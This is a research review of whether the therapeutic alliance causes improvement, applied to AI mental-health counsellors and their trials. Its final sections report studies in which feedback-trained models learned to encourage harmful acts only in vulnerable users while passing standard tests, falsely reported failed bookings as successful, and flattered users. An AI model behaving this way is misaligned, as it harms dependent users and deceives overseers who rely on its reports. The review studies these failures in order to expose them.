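### Which comes first

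Suppose a student starts therapy for anxiety in the month before her exams. The exams end, she sleeps properly again, and after the third session she gives her therapist the highest rating. Three months later she is well. Her case adds to the correlation between alliance and outcome even if the alliance contributed nothing to her recovery. A trusting temperament could also produce this pattern, by helping a patient get on with both her therapist and the friends who support her.

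Flückiger and colleagues point out that randomly assigning patients to a good or a bad alliance is impossible, both ethically and conceptually. Researchers can try to improve the alliance indirectly, for example by supervising therapists, but most of the evidence comes from statistical adjustment. In 66 studies that reported both figures, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.25 before adjusting for patients' condition at intake and similar factors and 0.22 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

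Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, examined this link more closely in 60 samples with 6,061 participants. The correlation stayed between 0.23 and 0.31, whether or not researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics at intake, other features of the treatment such as the therapist's competence, or both. So the severity of patients' problems at the start does not explain the link away. However, adjustment removes only the influence of what researchers measured. If nobody recorded the date of the student's exams or how easily she trusts people, the adjusted figure still includes their influence. The two meta-analyses also share four researchers and overlapping studies, so the second is more a refinement of the first than an independent check.

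Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, used a trial that had randomly assigned 308 people with early psychosis to cognitive behavioural therapy, supportive counselling or routine care alone. Because the offer of therapy was random, it could not have depended on anyone's temperament. They used the differences that the offer produced to estimate therapy's effect at different levels of alliance, a method known as instrumental variable analysis. They concluded that therapy could help or harm, depending on the alliance. If they are right, a patient who does not get on with her therapist may be worse off for staying. The method relies on the assumption that the offer affected patients only through the therapy they then received, and the finding may not extend to milder conditions.

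### Following the same patients from session to session

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, directly examined the order in which alliance and symptoms change. They used individual data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries and ran the same analysis on every dataset for sessions 1 to 7. Patients usually reported their symptoms before a session and rated the alliance after it.

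The analysis compares each patient only with herself, by expressing every score as a distance from her own average in units of her own usual variation. This removes the effect of a tendency to rate everybody generously, and most of the effect of stable traits such as a trusting temperament. The analysis then tests whether an unusually good alliance after one session precedes unusually mild symptoms at the start of the next, allowing for how bad her symptoms were a session earlier. It also tests whether unusually bad symptoms before a session precede an unusually poor alliance after it.

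Alliance and symptoms each predicted the other. When a patient's alliance was one standard deviation above her own average, her symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations below their own average (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.092). For a patient whose depression score has a standard deviation of four points from session to session, that is about a quarter of a point. Symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual preceded an alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower than usual (95% confidence interval 0.081 to 0.215).

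The effect of symptoms on the alliance was measured within a session, over about 50 minutes, and the effect of the alliance on symptoms was measured between sessions, over about a week. The first effect looks more than twice as large, but the second had far more time to fade, so the figures do not show that symptoms affect the alliance more than it affects them.

These results suggest that the early alliance is partly, but not only, a result of improvement. Flückiger and colleagues describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance and milder symptoms reinforce each other. The effect of the alliance on later symptoms was larger in patients whose alliances were generally strong and smaller in those with severe symptoms, so the spiral may be weakest for the people who most need it.

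The study still does not prove that the alliance causes improvement. Patients filled in both questionnaires, so a good mood could have made both sets of answers more positive. A job offer between sessions could do the same, and comparing a patient with herself does not remove the effects of such events. The published equation also has no term for the passage of time, so part of the effect may arise because many patients get better and warm to their therapists over the same weeks. The results varied a good deal among the 17 studies and cover only the early phase of treatment.

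### Differences between therapists

At a hypothetical clinic, Anna's patients give her an average alliance score of 4.3, Ben's give him 3.7, and Anna's patients recover more often. Among Anna's patients, those who rate her 4.8 do better than those who rate her 3.8, but this difference may have more to do with the patients than with Anna.

Both patterns contribute to the overall correlation. If the clinic assigned patients more or less by chance, the gap between Anna and Ben suggests that Ben could help more people by learning what Anna does, but the gap among Anna's own patients does not suggest this.

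Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, used the number of patients per therapist in 152 studies to look for therapists' contribution to the correlation between alliance and outcome. If a study has only one therapist, all the differences in alliance are among that therapist's patients. The more therapists a study has relative to patients, the more the alliance can vary between therapists. The number of patients per therapist was related to the size of the correlation, even after the researchers controlled for the rater, questionnaire, research design and personality disorder. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, conclude that therapists who build better alliances on average also treat patients somewhat more successfully.

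Not every study agrees. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, young people in mental health and addiction treatment tended to do better if they reported a stronger alliance than their therapist's other clients, but therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances did not have better outcomes. Researchers are also unsure how much therapists differ. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, differences between therapists accounted for 1% to 19% of the variation in patients' reported outcomes, depending on the measure. Ratings of the therapists' competence did not predict those outcomes.

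Even a large and consistent therapist effect would leave some doubt about whether the alliance itself helps patients recover. A therapist who is good at building alliances may also be good at choosing the right treatment, and her patients may recover because of the treatment.

### Why one AI system is like one therapist

For this purpose, an AI counsellor is a single therapist with a very large caseload. Its users may have quite different conversations with it, but largely because they write different things. When one user rates the alliance 4.8 and another 3.8, the difference comes from the users, their circumstances and how their conversations happened to go. However many users the operator studies, they are all equivalent to Anna's patients, and it has no equivalent of Ben's patients to compare them with.

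To get a contrast like the one between Anna and Ben, the operator has to compare versions of the system. For example, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of its chatbot, one warmer than the other.

| | Mean alliance | Mean fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer version | 4.2 | 3 points |
| Plainer version | 3.7 | 5 points |

Suppose that within each version, users who report a stronger alliance also improve more. An analyst with data only on the warmer version will see that correlation and may recommend making the chatbot even warmer. The comparison between versions shows that this would probably be a mistake. The correlation within each version is real, but it reflects differences between users, which the company cannot change.

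Random assignment is important because users who sign up at different times may differ. If the company replaces the plainer version with the warmer one in January and compares users before and after, any difference it finds may come from who signed up rather than from the warmth. Versions also tend to differ in more than warmth. A new model may also give better advice, and a comparison of just two versions cannot separate the two effects. Trials of AI systems can separate them better by changing one feature at a time.

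### What can carry over to AI counsellors

The most reasonable hypothesis to carry over from human therapy is that users of one AI counsellor who have a stronger early alliance will improve somewhat more than its other users. A correlation of around 0.2 would match human therapy. Any operator with early alliance ratings and later symptom scores can test this. It is also worth testing whether alliance and symptoms affect each other, and a chatbot can easily ask about symptoms before a conversation and about the alliance afterwards. If they do, some of a service's high alliance ratings will come from people who were getting better anyway.

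Patients in human psychotherapy who have a stronger alliance are also slightly less likely to drop out. This link already looks doubtful for AI, because people who left the chatbot Clare early had started with higher alliance scores than those who stayed. Patients who stay in treatment also do not necessarily improve. *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* summarises a study in which patients in individual therapy with a stronger early alliance were more likely to complete treatment, but were not less depressed or anxious at the end.

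The human evidence does not support the claim that improving an AI counsellor's ability to form an alliance will improve its users' outcomes. Researchers have not firmly established this even for human therapists. The most directly relevant correlational evidence compares therapists with one another, and a single AI system has no equivalent. The 8% figure describes people working with human therapists, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how much alliance matters for its own product.

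We also cannot assume that a high score reflects the same process. Flückiger and colleagues advise therapists that agreeing on goals and tasks does not mean automatically accepting what the patient wants, and that a strong alliance often results from negotiation. In their example, a client calls his therapist the expert and asks to be shown the best way forward. The therapist thanks him for his trust but says that they need a common understanding. The client then admits that he finds his thought diary silly and hard work, and later that he is afraid of looking honestly at a wilder side of himself. A sycophantic model might have accepted the role of expert and set him more diary entries. The client could then have given it a high score for agreement on tasks without ever saying what he thought of the diary.

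## Testing whether the bond with an AI counsellor improves outcomes

An AI counsellor can help people even if their bond with it contributes nothing, for instance by teaching breathing exercises that help them sleep. Researchers can test whether a system helps by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to go without. To test whether the bond explains the help, they also have to vary the bond, for instance by making one version of the chatbot warmer than another. Several trials have compared users with non-users, but the few experiments that varied warmth took place outside mental health treatment.

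### Does the system help?

The largest trial tested Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp and iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from several kinds of therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, Kai users afterwards scored 2.17 points lower than students in group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. Their depression scores were 1.99 points lower than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

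Kai appears to have done better than a treatment led by psychologists, but for anxiety that treatment was no more effective than the waiting list. A companion paper under the same trial registration, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives average anxiety scores for 977 students.

| | Start | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
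| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's advantage comes from the other two groups getting worse. Kai's users lived through the same months of national stress, and a waiting list is there to account for such events, so this isn't a flaw in the trial. But it means Kai prevented a rise in anxiety at least as much as it reduced the anxiety students already had. The benefit was clearer among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety. According to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, 57.9% of them fell below the clinical cutoff with Kai, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list.

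The comparison with group therapy is weak evidence about therapy in general. Each group had about 20 students and met for 90 minutes a week, while Kai was available at any hour and adapted its exercises to the user. Group therapy did reduce depression compared with the waiting list. Kai reduced it more, but the difference was too small to meet the companion paper's stricter statistical threshold. Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy".

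She also has a stake in it as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). The trial had some protection against bias, since a research assistant unconnected to the company randomised the students and the data analysts did not know who was in which group. However, the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began, according to the companion paper. The students also knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. About 35% of each group had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up (Psychiatric News, *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*), so the evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker than the evidence at twelve weeks.

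The Therabot trial reported larger effects in people with more serious problems. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list, and followed them up at eight weeks. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that, among those assigned to Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns. The effect sizes were all between 0.82 and 0.85 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. People in the Therabot group used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 hours, under a crisis-detection protocol that a commercial service may not have.

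A trial in the National Health Service (NHS) found no such benefit, but it was too small to be conclusive. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered Wysa to patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. They planned to recruit 480 people, randomised 76 and could analyse 46. Over twelve weeks, depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. After adjustment for starting scores, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.8 points in Wysa's favour to 3.4 points against it. Meinert and colleagues had set 2 points as a meaningful difference, so the result is compatible with a meaningful benefit, no effect or meaningful harm. Both groups averaged about six NHS therapy sessions during the trial, which left less room for a chatbot to improve outcomes.

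A specialised AI counsellor may help people but be no better than a general-purpose chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues compared ChatMind, a chatbot that delivers solution-focused therapy, with ChatGPT and with no chatbot at all (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, 2026). They told ChatGPT users to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them. After three weeks, ChatMind had reduced depression by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome.

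The trial split 147 people into three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so the specialised method may also have had less chance to work. Still, anyone paying for a purpose-built system has good reason to ask its maker for a comparison with a general-purpose chatbot, because a comparison with a waiting list cannot show that the specialised design was worth the money.

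Studies with no comparison group are weaker still. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of Ash, a chatbot whose maker employs some of the researchers. Depression fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, but the statistical model classed 57% of users as not responding. Some of the average improvement may have come from the passage of time or users' expectations. Hull and colleagues cite a placebo effect of 0.28 standard deviations for digital interventions, more than half the benefit that ChatMind and ChatGPT showed over no chatbot.

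The trials give fair evidence that some AI counsellors reduce mild to moderate symptoms over a few weeks, compared with doing nothing, but they do not show that the bond causes the improvement. Neither the Wysa trial nor the ChatMind trial included alliance among its outcomes. Therabot's users rated the alliance, but Schläpfer and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that recent research on AI agents had not examined how alliance related to outcomes, even where the data existed.

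### Does the bond explain the help?

The Kai trial did examine the alliance, and its abstract can easily mislead a reader about the result. It says that alliance was associated with symptom improvement at β = −0.58. A β of this kind gives the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in another, so −0.58 would be far stronger than anything in the research on human therapists. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) sets out the steps separately:

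- from alliance to engagement, β = 0.31
- from engagement to symptom improvement, β = −0.58
- from alliance to symptom improvement by way of engagement, β = −0.18

The third figure is the product of the other two (0.31 × −0.58 = −0.18). Shoshani likewise says in her HCPLive interview that alliance predicted engagement and engagement predicted improvement. The figure for alliance is therefore −0.18, while −0.58 is the figure for students' use of Kai.

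Even that smaller figure depends on the assumption that the alliance came first. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists the students' ratings of Kai at three months, the same point as the final symptom questionnaires, when students already knew whether they felt better. Suppose Kai's exercises calmed a student in the second week, so she kept using it and rated it highly in the twelfth. Cases like hers would produce the same links among alliance, engagement and improvement, even though the alliance came last.

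The ratings also covered only part of the alliance, because students answered 15 adapted items about warmth, empathy and professionalism, which barely measure whether they and Kai agreed on goals or tasks. Dolan reports that students rated Kai about as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the groups. If so, a stronger bond cannot explain why Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, though it could still explain why some Kai users did better than others.

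The CanRelax study had better timing because it measured alliance before the outcome. Its app offers relaxation and mindfulness exercises to adults with cancer, and a rule-based agent called Lumy coaches them each week. Schläpfer and colleagues compared 117 users' alliance ratings at week 4 with their distress at week 10. After adjustment for initial distress, age, sex and expectations of the app, users with a stronger alliance had slightly less distress, with a correlation of −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.00). This is close in size to the correlation of about 0.2 expected from research on human therapy.

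The link was clearer for agreement on tasks (−0.20) and goals (−0.19) than for bond (−0.10, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.09). The bond may still matter, because the three intervals overlap heavily and many users gave Lumy nearly the highest possible bond score, which makes any link harder to detect. But the study gives developers no reason to think that a warmer Lumy would reduce distress, and slightly more reason to try to make the exercises seem sensible to users.

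Measuring the alliance at week 4 does not fully settle whether the alliance or the improvement came first either. The analysis adjusted for distress at the start but not at week 4. Someone who had improved a great deal by then could have rated the alliance highly because of that improvement and stayed well until week 10. The researchers also left out 160 of the 277 people with data because their follow-up was incomplete. Those people looked similar to the others at the start, but nobody knows whether they liked Lumy less or got worse.

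In the Ash study, alliance at week 2 predicted depression (β = −0.16) and anxiety (β = −0.15) at week 6. These links are also small and leave the same doubt about which change came first. A later study of the same chatbot, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), found that all four of its measures of use predicted alliance at week 4, whereas in the Kai analysis alliance predicted use. Both could be true, but if alliance and use rise together, a service's staff cannot assume that the stronger bond made people use it more.

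University of Sussex researchers made a stronger claim from weaker evidence. They examined feedback from about 4,000 Wysa users and concluded that therapy was more successful when people developed emotional intimacy with the app (Health Tech World, *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot*, 2025). They describe a loop in which users disclose something personal, feel safe and grateful, and then notice more confidence and energy. This is a plausible account of how a bond could help, and users' own words are a good source for such accounts, but feedback cannot show that the intimacy came before the improvement. The researchers also warn that users can become stuck in the loop if the chatbot fails to challenge dangerous perceptions.

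### Experiments that vary warmth

A chatbot's warmth may vary little in ordinary use. Hull and colleagues found that Ash expressed empathy or validation in 97% of conversation segments, so almost no users experienced Ash without them. Researchers who want to compare different levels of warmth therefore have to vary it themselves.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified the pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of that pattern. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, talked about itself and showed interest in the user, while the most relationship-avoiding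 one was cold and formal. A separate check with 297 people confirmed that the versions differed in steady steps and that their replies stayed coherent.

They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

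| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0 to 100) | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable (0 to 100) | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful (0 to 100) | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions liked them more and felt better understood, by about 10 points out of 100. Liking and feeling understood are close to what a bond questionnaire measures. These people were also sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points. But their emotional health score, in which Kirk and colleagues combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was no different after a month. Their mood improved more during each conversation, but that advantage shrank over the weeks.

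The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded, from 11 points more engaging than the others at the first conversation to only 4 points by the twentieth. A developer who tests two versions of a counsellor for a day will therefore overestimate how much users will prefer the warmer one a month later. Moderately relationship-seeking versions scored highest, and the most extreme version put people off.

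People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This second comparison is less secure because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people at random between those two groups.

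This is the best evidence so far that a stronger bond with an AI system does not by itself improve wellbeing, but it is not a test of therapy. The participants represented the general population and had not come for treatment, so many had little room to improve. The model also offered no course of exercises, which participants might have been more likely to finish if they had a stronger bond with it. Relationship-seeking also differs from a therapist's warmth. A good therapist shows that she understands the client but does not usually tell him about her own life or try to become his friend.

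A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to be more physically active, all with the same model and core content. One avoided empathy, one had the model's ordinary empathy, and one looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and answered them as a health professional might. Thirteen people used the three versions in turn over six weeks.

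The participants struggled to tell the versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But the more empathetic versions were associated with a larger average increase in steps and a faster increase in people's intention to follow the advice. Thirteen people are too few to establish an effect, and step counts can change for many reasons in six weeks. The result is mainly useful as a warning that a study measuring only the perceived alliance can't detect any effect empathy has on what people do if it doesn't also change how they rate the chatbot.

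Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot is not enough to test whether their bond with it improves outcomes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI. It also examined whether people who saw Replika as more human reported greater effects on their social lives. The random assignment supports the comparison between the two groups, but not the one among Replika users, because nobody assigned them to see it as human.

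### A trial that could answer the question

A convincing trial would give people who want treatment the same therapy from counsellors that differ only in warmth. Both versions would use the same exercises in the same order, the same explanations and the same safety rules. The plain version would be polite and clear, and the warm one would also acknowledge feelings, remember what mattered to the user and express encouragement. The trial doesn't need a cold version, which might leave some people feeling worse. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding model felt worse for it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

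Keeping the technique constant is difficult with a language model. An instruction to be warmer may also make it write more, ask fewer hard questions or agree more readily, and the trial would then test sycophancy as well as warmth. Researchers need to check the transcripts for such changes. Raters who do not know which version they are reading could count how often the model proposes an exercise, asks whether the user did the last one and disagrees with the user. Software could do much of this work. Hull and colleagues used a language model to sort Ash's replies into ten families of technique. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and a majority agreed with the software in 41 of the 44 cases where it had found a technique and in all 11 where it had not.

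Users have to rate the alliance before the change in symptoms that the rating should predict. They could rate both alliance and symptoms at week 3, once they have tried some exercises, and the analysis would measure how symptoms change between then and week 12. Adjusting for symptoms at week 3 would keep someone who had already recovered by then from counting as evidence that the alliance works.

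Clinicians who do not know which version a person used should rate the main outcome by interview. User questionnaires are cheap and worth keeping, but a friendly chatbot may make people answer every question more cheerfully. If the warm version improves users' ratings but not clinicians' ratings, the researchers should suspect that the warm version changed how people answered.

Dropouts can make one version look better than another when both work equally well. Suppose that the warm and plain versions each have 100 users, that half of each group improve by 6 points and half not at all, and that warmth has no effect on improvement. The average improvement is 3 points in both groups. Now suppose that 30 of the people who did not improve give up on the plain version and stop answering questionnaires, while everyone stays with the warm one. The average for the plain version rises to 4.3 points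 among its remaining 70 users, so it looks better only because many of the people it didn't help are no longer counted.

Researchers therefore need to follow everyone, including people who have deleted the app, and paying participants helps. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, offered participants up to $275, and 95% were still taking part after two weeks. However, part of that money was for spending an hour a week with the chatbot. A trial of warmth should pay people only for answering questions, because paying them to use the chatbot would hide any tendency of the warm version to keep them coming back.

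The trial would also have to be large. Suppose the warm version raises alliance by half a standard deviation and the CanRelax correlation of 0.18 is entirely causal. Symptoms should then improve by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 standard deviations more with the warm version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, a trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each, or about 1,940 here. If the warm version improves only the bond, and the correlation of 0.10 applies instead, the expected difference is 0.05 and each group needs about 6,300 people.

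The confidence interval for emotional health in the study by Kirk and colleagues excludes benefits much larger than 0.05 standard deviations, but the CanRelax figure for bond would predict a benefit of only about that size. The study is therefore evidence against a large benefit from warmth, but is less informative about whether there is a small one. Detecting such a small effect would take thousands of participants, which a company with a large user base could recruit but a hospital could not. Such a company might also change its chatbot's warmth for all its users at once.

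The trial could come out in several ways.

| Alliance with the warm version | Symptoms with the warm version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Better | Warmth helps, perhaps through the bond |
| Stronger | No different | A stronger bond adds little to this treatment |
| Stronger | Worse | Warmth gets in the way of treatment |
| No different | Better | Warmth helps in a way that alliance ratings miss |

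If the warm version improves both alliance and symptoms, the trial shows that warmth helps, but not that it helps through the alliance. Suppose the warm version raises alliance by 0.5 points and lowers depression by 0.4 points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives an estimate that each extra point of alliance lowers depression by 0.8 points. This estimate is valid only if warmth affects depression solely through the alliance. Warmth might also make people use the counsellor more often, and the extra practice could help them however they feel about it. To test this, a third group could use the plain version with frequent reminders to practise. If they practise and improve as much as users of the warm version, the operator can get the benefit from reminders without trying to deepen users' attachment to the counsellor.

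## How a strong bond can hide harmful advice

A strong alliance can hide harm through a series of ordinary reactions. Take the woman whose AI counsellor suggested that she order her shopping online because she had panic attacks in supermarkets. She trusts the counsellor, so when her sister remarks that she hardly goes out any more, she decides that her sister doesn't understand. One evening she wonders about it herself, but the counsellor has been kind to her, so she lets the thought go. She says nothing to her doctor, who doesn't know she uses the service. She gives the session five stars. The developer counts the rating as a success and may train the next version to produce more conversations like hers.

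Researchers have some evidence for each of these steps, but have mostly studied them separately, with different people and systems. They have good evidence that users rate misleading advice highly, but much weaker evidence that the bond itself, rather than the pleasure of being agreed with, stops users from noticing that the advice is misleading.

### Why clients keep doubts to themselves

Clients sometimes hide their doubts from human therapists. David Rennie interviewed 14 clients as they reviewed a recording of a recent session (*Clients' Deference in Psychotherapy*, 1994). They described holding back criticism, going along with approaches they doubted and making allowances for the therapist's mistakes. Clara Hill and colleagues asked 26 pairs of clients and therapists what they had kept from each other (*Beneath the Surface of Long-Term Therapy*, 1993). Clients hid negative reactions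 more than other kinds, and therapists were usually poor at guessing what clients had left unsaid. Therapists also often miss a client's deterioration, so they lose a warning they need when clients stay silent.

Both studies are small, and neither shows that a stronger bond makes clients hide more. A client may say nothing because she likes her therapist and doesn't want to hurt him, or because she doesn't trust him enough to complain.

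Some of these motives should matter less with a machine, which has no feelings to hurt. In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 34 of the 73 students said they used chatbots partly because they found them easier to talk to than a real person. They may admit more to a chatbot than they would to a therapist. But if a user types a doubt into the chat, nobody who can act on it will see it unless the operator has arranged for someone to look. Few of the students reported negative experiences with chatbots, which could mean either that the advice was good or that bad advice went unnoticed.

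The largest study of what users do with misleading answers is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two outside research groups. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, then for signs that this had happened, which they found in 0.048% of all the conversations, or about 720. Some users had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

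Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives, were quicker to see a mistake. Many immediately regretted sending them, and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". One likely reason is that a badly judged message brings an angry reply, while a false belief can go unchallenged for months. The method partly explains the contrast, though, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of a harmful action.

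Sharma and colleagues also rated how attached users seemed to be. Severe attachment included statements such as "I don't know who I am without you". Among conversations with at least a moderate potential to mislead or disempower the user, those with stronger attachment more often showed signs of actual harm. This is the most direct large-scale evidence that a bond and undetected harm occur together. It doesn't establish that the bond caused the harm, because isolated or unwell people may be more likely both to become attached and to adopt false beliefs. Attached users may also write more about their lives, which would make harm easier to detect in their transcripts.

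### High ratings for misleading advice

People tend to like sycophantic advice even when it distorts their judgment. In the published version of their study, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a version that disapproved of their actions. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

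The effect also appeared in the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the experiments with imagined conflicts. After a non-sycophantic AI reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

These were everyday quarrels, and nobody was in treatment. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral version for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Flattery may therefore explain only part of the difference, with the rest coming from disapproval making people more contrite. Participants still gave better ratings to the version that left them less willing to apologise, so a service that relied on those ratings would have chosen it.

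Ratings from real users follow the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Only some users click those buttons, so this may not hold for everyone, but a developer who trains on the ratings is using only those users' opinions.

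### Training on approval

Two years earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In one setting, which imitated therapy, a simulated client told the chatbot that he strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and a second language model decided whether he would give the reply a thumbs-up. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely, and the cycle repeated.

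When every simulated client rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds, although it had almost never done so at the start. The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of clients reward harmful replies. They described these clients to the model as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot therapist, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions did not call the clients gullible.

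Such behaviour would be hard for an operator to find. If 2% of clients are affected, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing none of them. If she does see one, she may mistake the reply for an isolated error. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the behaviour either. With 2% of clients affected, the trained model scored about the same as it had before training.

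The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful encouragement. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in a separate setting, where the chatbot made travel bookings, the filtered model learned to talk customers out of booking, whereas the unfiltered one had learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter was less likely to catch the new behaviour.

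The simulation involved no real users, and the researchers chose feedback that would reward harm. The basic warning became more credible after OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, probably partly because of users' ratings. The model flattered users in general, so the fault was easy to notice within days. A model that flattered only its most dependent users could go unnoticed for much longer.

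Leaving out users' ratings doesn't fully solve the problem either. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Buyers of an AI counsellor should therefore ask who or what judged the model's answers in training.

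### When warmth makes answers less accurate

A developer can also make a counsellor less reliable just by training it to sound kind. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their content. They trained five models on the rewritten responses and asked them questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models' average error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

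The gap depended on what else the user's message contained.

| Message | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Many of a counsellor's clients are sad and hold mistaken beliefs about themselves, so these results should worry anyone who builds an AI counsellor. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. All but one small warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

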